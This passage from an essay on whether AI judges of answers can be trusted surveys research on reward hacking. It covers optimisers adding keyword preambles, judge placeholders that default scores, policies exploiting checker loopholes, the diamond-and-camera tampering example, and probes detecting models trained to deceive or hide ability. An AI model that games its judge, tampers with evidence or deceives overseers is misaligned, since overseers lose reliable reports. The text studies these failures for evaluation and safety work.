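M comparisons cover at most 2M replies. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average, a gap that grows very slowly with m. If we ignore p, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit by a factor of only about 1.4. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

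A developer could use such a law to decide when to stop training. But it describes the average effect of a judge's imperfections, so it would not show that one kind of bad reply was about to become common.

Optimisation can find such a weakness without changing the policy's parameters. Wahi describes a system in which one language model rewrote the instructions for a second model that reviewed contracts, and kept the versions that scored well. A judge compared the reviewer's explanations with reference explanations and gave a lot of weight to certain key terms. The rewriting model added a fixed preamble full of those terms to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer got no better at finding defects.

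In another of Wahi's incidents, the weakness was in the software around the judge. The system was rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software quality closer to human ones. One version replaced the whole marking scheme with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained any ratings, and the software filled each gap with a 3 out of 5. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's original scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the new instructions. In a third incident, a faulty label marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the reviewer's instructions. These incidents come from Wahi's own systems, whose test sets had between 9 and 100 cases, so they don't show how common the problem is.

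### Random errors and repeatable ones

Many developers train successfully with imperfect judges, so training can't amplify every error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

The best-known evidence in favour of imperfect judges comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short programming problems, using the results of software tests as the reward. For a randomly chosen fraction of problems, they deliberately reversed the results for every answer the model had just given. At the tested reversal rates up to 20%, the average score on other problems stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without corruption. It stayed within about two points at 30%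 and dropped substantially at 40%. The estimates are rough, and at 20% the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Training is this robust because reversed results cancel only part of the signal from correct ones. The method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. When all the results for a problem are reversed, it reinforces the worse ones instead. If that happens with probability p, the average signal falls to (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p of its original strength. At 20% corruption, 60% of the signal remains and still favors the better answers, and at 50% none remains. The researchers draw new errors each time a problem is repeated, so the errors tend to cancel out.

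The toy model gives a similar result for errors on individual answers. If a judge misjudges a random 20% of answers, it accepts 80% of right ones and 20% of wrong ones. Right answers are still accepted more often, and no kind of wrong answer is favored over another. In these experiments, however, random errors on individual answers did more harm than reversals of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, individual errors reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while group reversals reduced it to 0.891.

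Plesner and colleagues state that their artificial errors do not model persistent blind spots. They also tried two language models as judges in place of the tests. With the larger judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871. With the smaller one, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. This pattern is consistent with reward hacking, but it comes from a single run, and the two scores came from different problems.

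A blind spot differs from random noise because the same wrong answer earns a reward every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors of their choice to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", and collapsed to 0.6% when the word was "python". With the perfect checker it reached 85.6%, according to the figures Gupta and Joshi give.

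The words had different effects because they usually appear with different kinds of text. "Certainly" can come before an ordinary worked solution, so the model could still reason correctly. With "python", it learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result.

Egashira's group also tested a checker that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, above or below, and another that allowed errors on one side only. The second checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the model trained with it ended up worse, perhaps because the rewards pushed all its answers in the same direction. A developer who chose the checker with the lower initial false acceptance rate would therefore have got the worse model.

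Repeatable rejections of correct answers did less harm. When the checker rejected everything written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

But not every repeatable false acceptance leads to collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small programming models on 250 tasks and compared two sets of software tests as the reward. The original set has about three tests per task and accepts some wrong programs every time they appear, while the other has about 105 per task. Before training, Zhang announced the analysis plan and what loss would count as negligible.

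The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the models trained on them were only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, and the data made a loss of more than 0.75 points unlikely. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during 400 training steps, or when Zhang continued to 800. Inspection found real mistakes in nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs in the main experiment, so these results weren't due to the stronger tests being too strict.

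A likely reason is that a gap in one task's tests rewards a few wrong programs for that task and doesn't help on the next, whereas an empty answer that a judge accepts works on every task. Zhang limits the claim to models of this size and training of this length, and a more capable model might find a general way to exploit weak tests. The wider evidence is similarly limited. Of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

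### Which loophole does a policy find first?

A judge can have many blind spots, and a policy may exploit only one of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which one. Their judges checked a policy's answers to mathematics problems against reference answers. The researchers studied 14 patterns of answers that have no mathematical content but that some judges still accept as correct.

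A pattern's exposure, measured before training, is how often the policy produced the pattern, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it and by 256, the number of answers in one training step. An exposure of 3 therefore means about three undeserved rewards per step.

On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. The researchers therefore planted them by taking 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replacing some with the patterns, and fine-tuning the policy on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these amounts across three versions of the policy, so that each pattern was rare in one version and common in another while the judge's acceptance rate for it stayed the same.

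The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three runs in which nothing had been planted. A pattern counted as exploited once its wrongly accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

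Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones, using 24 of the runs. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure would score 1.

| Measure taken before training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 0.937 |
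| How often the policy produces the pattern | 0.847 |
| The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 |

The acceptance rate alone does nearly as well as exposure here, because many of the patterns rarely fooled the judge and were easy to rule out. It does much worse at predicting which pattern comes first. The figure for accuracy also needs some care, because each judge has only one accuracy score, which can't distinguish between patterns in the same run. Still, a value below 0.5 means that higher accuracy did not go with less exploitation.

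Two judges illustrate this, a small general model and the same model after extra training in checking answers. The extra training raised accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The extra training had also made the judge more likely to accept some of the patterns, including one that it accepted on 63% of problems, compared with 13% before. The accuracy test could not have revealed this change because it contained the policy's ordinary answers, in which such patterns hardly ever appear. But the most accurate of the four judges in these 24 runs accepted almost none of the patterns and no policy exploited it, so high accuracy isn't a danger in itself.

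Six further runs tested whether both factors in exposure matter. The researchers planted only two patterns in each, so that exposure favoured one pattern and one of its factors favoured the other. Two of these runs used the same judge:

| Run | Pattern | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
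| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In the first run, for example, the exposure of pattern A was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. Pattern B came second in one run and first in the other, although the judge was equally susceptible to it in both. Exposure correctly predicted the pattern in all six runs, and each time exploitation began within the range of steps the researchers had written down beforehand.

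Difficulty mattered a great deal. All the exploitation took place on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on problems that it had solved five to seven times. The training method helps to explain why. It compares eight answers to the same problem, and if the judge accepts a fraction q of them, each accepted answer receives a boost of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

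The boost is 1.62 when the judge accepts two answers out of eight, but only 0.54 when it accepts six. A trick that succeeds is therefore rewarded more when honest attempts seldom do. The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. But if difficulty is most of it, judges are easiest to exploit on the problems where a policy still has the most to learn.

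Blocking one pattern did not stop the exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the runs with a rule that rejected a single pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited another one instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as it had without the rule. Retraining the judge may work better. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, it prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances, but a new search still found patterns that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

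Exposure also did not predict what happened after the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and the judge accepted it more often than the first. This makes sense because once most answers use a trick that the judge usually accepts, only a trick that it accepts even more often earns above-average reward.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers put the loopholes within the policy's reach. In most runs, planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and where nothing was planted, no exploitation occurred. The results therefore concern which known loophole a policy will exploit first, not how often policies find loopholes unaided. They also come from one small policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. A larger policy might produce tricks that are not among the 14. Zhang's programming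 study suggests a further limit. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones, which amounts to measuring exposure task by task. The count was a good predictor of where undeserved rewards would occur, but those errors did not spread.

### Exposure and errors that could easily happen

Exposure resembles the idea of an error that could easily happen. An error could easily happen only if a misleading case is close at hand and the judge would get it wrong, and exposure multiplies a measure of each. The judge's acceptance rate for a pattern shows what the judge would do if it received that kind of wrong answer, which is roughly what the sensitivity condition concerns. It doesn't show whether the judge could easily receive one. A façade in Sweden would fool Henry just as well as one beside his road, but only the one beside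 his road threatens his knowledge of barns. A district full of crude cardboard barns that fool nobody wouldn't threaten it either.

Vandenburgh uses an error's probability, given the verdict, to decide whether the error is nearby. That probability can be calculated from exposure. In the first run of the table above, the judge accepted between 21% and 22% of the starting policy's answers, or about 55 per step. Pattern A, with an exposure of 3.33, therefore made up about 6% of the accepted answers.

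Training changes this probability, whereas the mix of patients in Vandenburgh's hospitals is fixed. In the toy model, empty answers make up less than 0.05% of accepted answers at the start and 82% after 132 steps. By any sensible threshold, the error is remote at first and nearby by the end. While a policy is still in training, we therefore have to ask which mistakes it could easily trigger now and which it might easily trigger after another hundred steps. By step 132, someone who sees only the word "accept" could easily have received an empty answer instead, so her belief is unsafe even if the answer is correct.

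She is better off if she can read the answer. If it is a full page of algebra, and the judge's only blind spot is for answers without mathematical content, the blind spot gives her no reason to doubt the verdict, however high its exposure. But if the judge overlooked misquoted theorems and she didn't know the theorems, training would reinforce that mistake just as easily, and nothing on the page would look wrong to her. She also couldn't work out the blind spot's exposure, because that requires counting the policy's wrong answers, and she can only count the ones that someone can recognise as wrong.

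## Can we trust a judge about answers that nobody can check?

A judge would be most useful for answers that no person can check, such as a proof too long for any expert to follow. A developer could train the judge on easier proofs, where experts are sure of the verdict, and hope that it stays accurate on the harder ones.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how this hope could fail. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would produce such a video by tampering with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken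 it.

To predict that video, the predictor would have to represent the tampering in some way, because the tampering produces the picture. The developers would like to ask, "Is the diamond still there?" and get an answer based on that information. Getting such answers is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people who ask.

One approach is to add a reporter, a part that answers questions, and train it on cases where people are confident of the answer, such as those where a weak AI system operates the vault and any tampering would be obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the actions and the video. They give the same answers in every training case, so their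 training scores are the same. They disagree only when someone tampers with the camera in a way that people wouldn't notice. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

Suppose expert markers label the proofs used to train a judge and never make a mistake. This judge, too, may learn either to report whether a proof is correct or to predict what the markers would say.

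| Proof | Judge that reports correctness | Judge that predicts the markers |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | Accept | Accept |
| Short, with a slip the markers would notice | Reject | Reject |
| Long and correct | Accept | Accept |
| Long, with a flaw the markers would miss | Reject | Accept |

Suppose the mathematician receives the long, correct proof, and a judge that predicts the markers' verdicts accepts it. She believes the proof is correct, and she is right. But if the proof had contained a flaw that the markers would miss, the judge would still have accepted it and she would still have believed it was correct. In cases like this, where a wrong answer would look right to people, her belief isn't sensitive, and she is right by luck.

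This depends on how the proof would most easily have gone wrong. If the most likely error was a simple algebra mistake, a judge that predicts the markers' verdicts would have caught it. In the vault, however, the system searches for actions that look good on camera, so undetectable tampering is the kind of failure to expect. Similarly, if developers trained a policy to win the judge's approval, errors that the judge can't detect are the kind to expect in its proofs.

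### The 2026 theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for a system's decisions, and diamonds for the score that the system is trained to maximise. An arrow into a decision also means that the system has that information when it decides. The variables with arrows into a system's decision are observable for the system, and all the others are latent.

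For the judge of proofs, let Y be whether the proof is correct, D the judge's verdict, E the markers' opinion and U the score. U is 1 if D matches E, and 0 otherwise. If the markers can't observe Y directly, there is no arrow from Y to U, so the truth can affect the score only through the markers' opinion.

An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if it is the answer that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. In symbols, the answer y is honest if, for every possible answer ŷ,

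Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the system observes),

where Pr is the probability in the system's own model. A football referee who relies on linesmen, and whose linesmen are right 99% of the time, is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations settle the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to get honest ones.

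The main theorem shows why this may fail. Suppose the evaluator (here, the markers) is right in every training situation but would be wrong in some situation outside training. Suppose also that the training strategy is indifferent between all systems that perform perfectly in training. Then it may produce a system that reports the evaluator's opinion instead of an honest one. The proof goes roughly like this:

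1. Consider two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best for both goals there.
3. A system that always gives the evaluator's answer therefore performs perfectly in training, even by the standard of truth.
4. In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong, and this system gives the wrong answer.
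5. A strategy that is indifferent between systems with perfect training performance may produce this one.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If a system can learn to predict those mistakes, it can maximise its score only by reporting the evaluator's opinion. Unpredictable mistakes do not necessarily have this effect.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that we can't be certain a system will be honest if its training feedback depends only on behaviour. The theorem doesn't specify a probability for "may produce", so it is compatible with a method that produces an honest judge 99 times in 100.

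The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If they could show that training favours simpler systems and that honest judges are simpler, the theorem would no longer apply. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural way to answer questions. They looked for training methods that would favour it, but found a possible way for each method to fail.

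A judge could plausibly have learned "say what the markers would say" instead of "say what is true", because the first rule describes exactly how its training labels were produced. One could object that the same argument would make us doubt a child who has practised only sums below 100, since the child might have learned a rule that gives different answers above 100. We don't usually worry about that, but such a rule would be contrived, so it is a less serious possibility.

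*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of evaluators during training and telling the model how good each one is. Developers would then ask the model what an ideal evaluator would say. This might work, but if no ideal evaluator labels any training answers, the model could still learn the wrong idea of what one would say.

### Looking inside the judge

The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings. The most common tool is a probe, a simple classifier whose input is a network's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output). Researchers train the probe to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a proof is valid.

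Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on pairs of answers in which the better-looking answer was deliberately the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on the judges' activations reached 84.6%. Length could explain much of this, since always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. But after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect.

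Across eight sets of comparisons, the probes averaged 72.1% accuracy and the verdicts 62.5%, though the verdicts were more accurate on one set. Probes gave no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a marking scheme. But Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that probes usually agreed with experts' ratings of summaries better than the judges' own scores did.

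Sometimes the information a probe finds is already in the model's output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It always answered "yes", although half the conclusions didn't follow. A probe of the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. But the model leaned more strongly towards "yes" when the conclusion was valid, and the strength of this preference alone gave an AUROC of 0.89. Changing the cut-off for a "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations.

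When the same kind of model had to follow long paths through a maze, which it couldn't do, the probe scored only 0.58. A probe can't recover an answer that the system never worked out. A judge may likewise fail to work out whether a very difficult proof is correct, leaving no answer to elicit.

### The same ambiguity inside the probe

If researchers train probes only on cases that people can check, the original problem returns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a simple game. A model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally that number but tell a rival the other one. In conversations with allies, the secret number and the number the model should say are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either.

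Jayabahu tested such a probe on a model that had learned, through rewards, to deceive rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC for the true number was 0.006, so it ranked almost every case the wrong way round. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000, which suggests that the model still represented the truth. In another test, two probes were both perfect on conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

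Perfect results on the checked cases did not show which of these two probes would track the truth elsewhere, just as perfect training results can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. In the game, adding labelled cases where the truth and the expected answer differ solved this problem, but we don't have such labels for proofs that nobody can check. The game was also easy in one respect, because the prompt stated the secret number and the probe may have just read a stored copy.

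One could train the probe on many kinds of checkable cases and hope it works on those nobody can check. The evidence for this is mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth or lie they were trained on, but one scored about 0.28 on other kinds. Training on all the kinds together gave good results on each. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for medical questions largely still worked when the style of language changed, but failed to transfer between two collections of exam questions.

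Other methods use no labels for the difficult task. Some train on an easier task, and others look for a set of answers that the model finds consistent. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the second approach worked notably well for guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. Models are much better at this than people, and the researchers knew the right answers, so they could test the method where human judgement is poor. But when they secretly defined a "better" poem as one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because the model had no way to infer that definition.

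Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches under harder conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave models a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, with a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. This is worrying because a method that fails to distinguish what is true from what somebody believes could easily settle on a human simulator. Canavan and colleagues also warn that where nobody has the right answers, such a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

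Examining a model's activations may also add little to asking the model whether it lied. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested eight models trained to have hidden goals and deny them. A probe detected the false denials with a median AUROC of 0.91, and asking the models whether they had lied gave the same median. An "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, scored 0.94. The probes did worst, between 0.60 and 0.64, on a model trained to hide its mathematical ability.

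These methods can still give the mathematician useful evidence. If a probe has a good record on varied cases and indicates that a proof the judge accepted is wrong, she has a reason to look again. She doesn't need to know whether the judge used the information that the probe found, which Mukherjee and Sitaram treat as a separate question. But when the probe and the judge agree about a proof that nobody can check, they may both be tracking what people would believe.

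### Zebras and disguised mules

Even for a proof that experts can follow, nobody can directly rule out a flaw that no checker would notice. Whether a mathematician can still know that the proof is correct depends on an old dispute about whether a zoo visitor can know that an animal is a zebra without being able to rule out that it is a painted mule.

In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, you see a striped animal in a pen marked "Zebra". It is a zebra, and you seem to know that it is. If it is a zebra, it isn't a mule that the zoo has painted to look like one. But a painted mule would look the same, and you haven't checked for paint, so it isn't clear whether you know that the animal isn't a painted mule.

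The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* (2001) states the principle roughly as follows: if you know p, and believe q because you know that p entails q, then you know q. So if you know that an animal is a zebra, and infer that it is not a disguised mule, you know that it is not a disguised mule. Most philosophers accept the principle, since deduction seems to be a good way to extend knowledge, but Dretske and Nozick reject it.

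Let p be "the student's proof is correct" and q be "the proof has no flaw that every checker would miss". Then p entails q. Suppose the mathematician's judge is good at catching ordinary mistakes, and flaws that every checker would miss are very rare.

On Nozick's view, she can know that the proof is correct (p) without knowing that it has no hidden flaw (q). If the proof had been wrong, it would have contained an ordinary mistake, the judge would have rejected it, and she wouldn't have believed p. But she doesn't know q, because if the proof had contained a hidden flaw, the judge would have accepted it and she would still have believed q.

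Safety theorists such as Sosa say that she can know both. Cases with hidden flaws are remote, so in every nearby case where the judge accepts a proof like this one, the proof is correct. A correct proof has no hidden flaw, so q is true in all those cases too. So if her basis for believing p makes that belief safe, it also makes her belief in q safe. The safety condition preserves closure in a case where sensitivity does not.

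Nozick's answer has the awkward result that the mathematician could truly say, "I know that this proof is correct, but I don't know whether it has a flaw that nobody would notice." Dretske (2014), in *The Case against Closure*, admits that such sentences sound ridiculous but argues that they can still be true. "The refrigerator is empty, but has lots of things in it" sounds ridiculous too, yet it is true if the things are gas molecules.

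Denying closure may lead to a worse problem than an odd sentence. "The proof is correct" is equivalent to "the proof is correct and has no hidden flaw". Nozick accepts that someone who knows a claim can know an equivalent one, so the mathematician can know the longer claim. But he then has to say that she can know the longer claim without being able to know its second half by dropping the first. John Hawthorne, replying to Dretske, considers this kind of result a strong reason to keep closure.

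The safety theorist's answer also seems to make knowledge of q too easy. The judge's verdict would have been the same if there had been a hidden flaw, so it is hard to see how she could learn from it that there isn't one. Dretske points out that a good reason to believe p need not be a reason to believe q. Looking at the animal is a good way to find out that it is a zebra rather than an antelope, but a poor way to test for paint. A safety theorist can reply that she knows q largely because hidden flaws hardly ever occur in her surroundings. Stine (1976) similarly says that visitors to an honest zoo don't need to rule out the possibility of a painted mule.

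This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes her knowledge depend on a fact that the judge can't confirm. If the proof came from a policy trained to win the judge's approval, hidden flaws might no longer be a remote possibility. In that case, an accepted proof could easily have contained a hidden flaw, and her belief that it is correct would be neither sensitive nor safe. Nozick and the safety theorists would then agree that she doesn't know the proof is correct, whatever they think about closure.

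## How should someone decide whether to rely on a particular judge?

Whether to rely on a judge depends on how often it is wrong about the kind of answers being judged, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time and money a check would take. People use judges because checking is slow and expensive, but for most answers somebody could check the verdict. The exceptions are answers with flaws that no checker would notice.

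### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a new judge rejects all 471 wrong answers in a test. Its observed false acceptance rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false acceptances among 471 independent wrong answers is (1 − f)⁴⁷¹, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.63%. At any higher rate, this result would have been less than 5% likely, so 0.63% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of wrong answers gives nearly the same figure. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the judge would have to reject about 3,000 wrong answers without a mistake. Adding right answers to the test doesn't change the bound.

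A bound of 0.6% may not be low enough for the AI system that keeps attempting a very hard problem until the judge accepts an answer, when only one attempt in 1,000 is right. If the new judge accepts 95% of right answers and 0.63% of wrong ones, which the clean test can't rule out, the first accepted answer has only a 13% chance of being right.

The calculation also assumes that the 471 answers are a random sample of the wrong answers the judge will receive. If they are variations on ten mistakes, and the judge treats all variations of a mistake alike, the test provides little more evidence than a test of ten answers. The upper bound for ten clean results is 26%.

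Medicine has long relied on tests of this kind. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because randomised trials have shown that they are effective. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, examine whether we could assess AI systems in the same way. They describe a trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women having breast screening either to two human readers or to one human reader and an AI system. The researchers did not need to know how the system read a scan to find that the two groups had similar cancer detection rates and that the system greatly reduced the staff's workload.

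But it is hard to predict which changes would invalidate such a result. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a system that has learned to diagnose Covid from symptoms such as a lost sense of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms may become less common and the system less accurate. Doctors can anticipate this only if they know which symptoms the system uses. For an AI judge, paired tests can provide some of this knowledge by revealing which features change its verdict.

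### A judge cannot certify itself

Gold labels are expensive, so it is tempting to let an AI judge supply them. The danger in this resembles the bootstrapping problem, which the philosopher Jonathan Vogel raised in 2000 as an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning:

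1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.

Roxanne believes the second claim only because of the first. She does the same every day, whatever the gauge reads, and eventually concludes from its perfect record that the gauge is reliable. Although she has never checked the fuel level with a dipstick, she is justified at every step on a simple reliabilist view, because her eyesight and the gauge are both reliable and the rest is ordinary reasoning.

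*Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* retells the philosopher Stewart Cohen's version of the bootstrapping problem, which is about colour vision. Someone looks at a series of cards, believes that each card is the colour it looks, and concludes that her colour vision is reliable. Cohen argued that the problem arises for reliabilism and for any other theory on which a source can justify a person's beliefs before she has any reason to think the source reliable.

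Titelbaum calls Roxanne's investigation a "no-lose investigation" because she knows beforehand that her observations may support the gauge but can't count against it, since she will call every reading correct. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man and orders him to describe his conquests, making up convincing ones if he has none. Even if the stories are true, the king can't learn from them whether the jester is a ladies' man. Melchior (2022), in *Précis on Knowing and Checking*, reaches a similar result through sensitivity. He thinks knowledge probably doesn't require sensitivity but checking does, so nobody can check a claim by a method that would have indicated it was true even if it had been false.

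Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, places the mistake earlier, at the second line of Roxanne's reasoning. He defends a qualified version of the view that we may trust a source only if we already have justification for thinking it reliable. On this view, Roxanne should never have believed that the tank was full. But the view also makes it hard to see how anyone could begin to trust any source, since the evidence for each one would have to come from another. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory that blocks bootstrapping leads to scepticism, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* says that there seems to be no completely satisfactory solution.

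The mathematician has the equivalent of a dipstick, because she can work through some of the proofs herself. A developer who instead has a second copy of the judge label the 1,000 test solutions is in Roxanne's position. If both copies respond only to layout, they will agree on every solution and the judge will seem perfect. A different model would make a better second judge because it could disagree with the first, and each disagreement would show that one of them was wrong. But the test still couldn't reveal mistakes that both judges make.

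Checking whether a judge's verdicts contradict each other can reveal that it makes mistakes, without any human labels. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, two at a time. If the summaries have a true order of quality, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made at least one mistake. When the judges compared coherence, such loops made up between 0.8% and 4.1% of all sets of three summaries, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. For one document, Mistral Small 3.1 produced loops in 17 of the 56 possible sets, while tossing a coin for each comparison would produce 14 on average. The absence of loops is weak evidence that a judge is reliable, though, because a judge that always preferred the shorter summary would never produce one.

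In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe AI agents that ask another language model for an opinion and then treat the reply as an observation, as if it had come from a database. They compare this to a Gettier case because the claim gains authority without gaining any connection to the facts. In their view, using one language model to judge another is unsound in such systems, and more capable models would not help.

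Romanchuk and Bondar are right that an opinion isn't an observation, but their conclusion goes too far. The judge in the running example is 47.5 times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one, so its verdict is evidence, whatever kind of system produced it. We know that ratio only because somebody measured the judge's error rates against labels that didn't come from the judge.

More verdicts can't replace those labels. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers who use judges without gold labels allow for chance in the sample of answers but not for uncertainty about the judge's quality. When Vossler and colleagues allowed for both, rankings based only on AI judges held up on many datasets but not all. They also give a formal argument that such rankings work better when the judge has two grades to choose from than when it has more.

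### When a check is worth its cost

The mathematician should rely on an accepted answer without checking it if

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of an error < cost of a check.

In the test, 8 of the 578 accepted solutions (1.4%) were wrong. Suppose a check costs 1 unit and always finds the error if there is one. If an error would cost 50, the expected loss without a check is 0.7, so she should rely on the judge. If an error would cost 500, the expected loss is 6.9, so she should check. The break-even point is an error cost of about 72. If a check finds only half of the errors, checking isn't worthwhile until an error costs about 145.

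The break-even point depends heavily on where the answers come from. The table applies the rule to situations from earlier sections. In every row, the judge accepts 95% of right answers, and it accepts 2% of wrong ones unless the table gives another figure.

| Source of the answers | Accepted answers that are wrong | Check if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Test solutions, 60% right | 1.4% | 72 |
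| Harder problems, 5% right | 28.6% | 3.5 |
| Harder problems, with 10% of wrong answers accepted | 66.7% | 1.5 |
| Repeated attempts until one is accepted, 0.1% right | 95.5% | 1.05 |

Computer scientists use a formal version of the rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, for systems that can decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a form in which the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining. The system should say "right" if the probability that the answer is right is above 1 − c, say "wrong" if it is below c, and otherwise decline. With two possible answers, c has to be below 0.5, because guessing has an average penalty of only 0.5. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of such systems, states more generally that declining must not carry a higher penalty than always answering.

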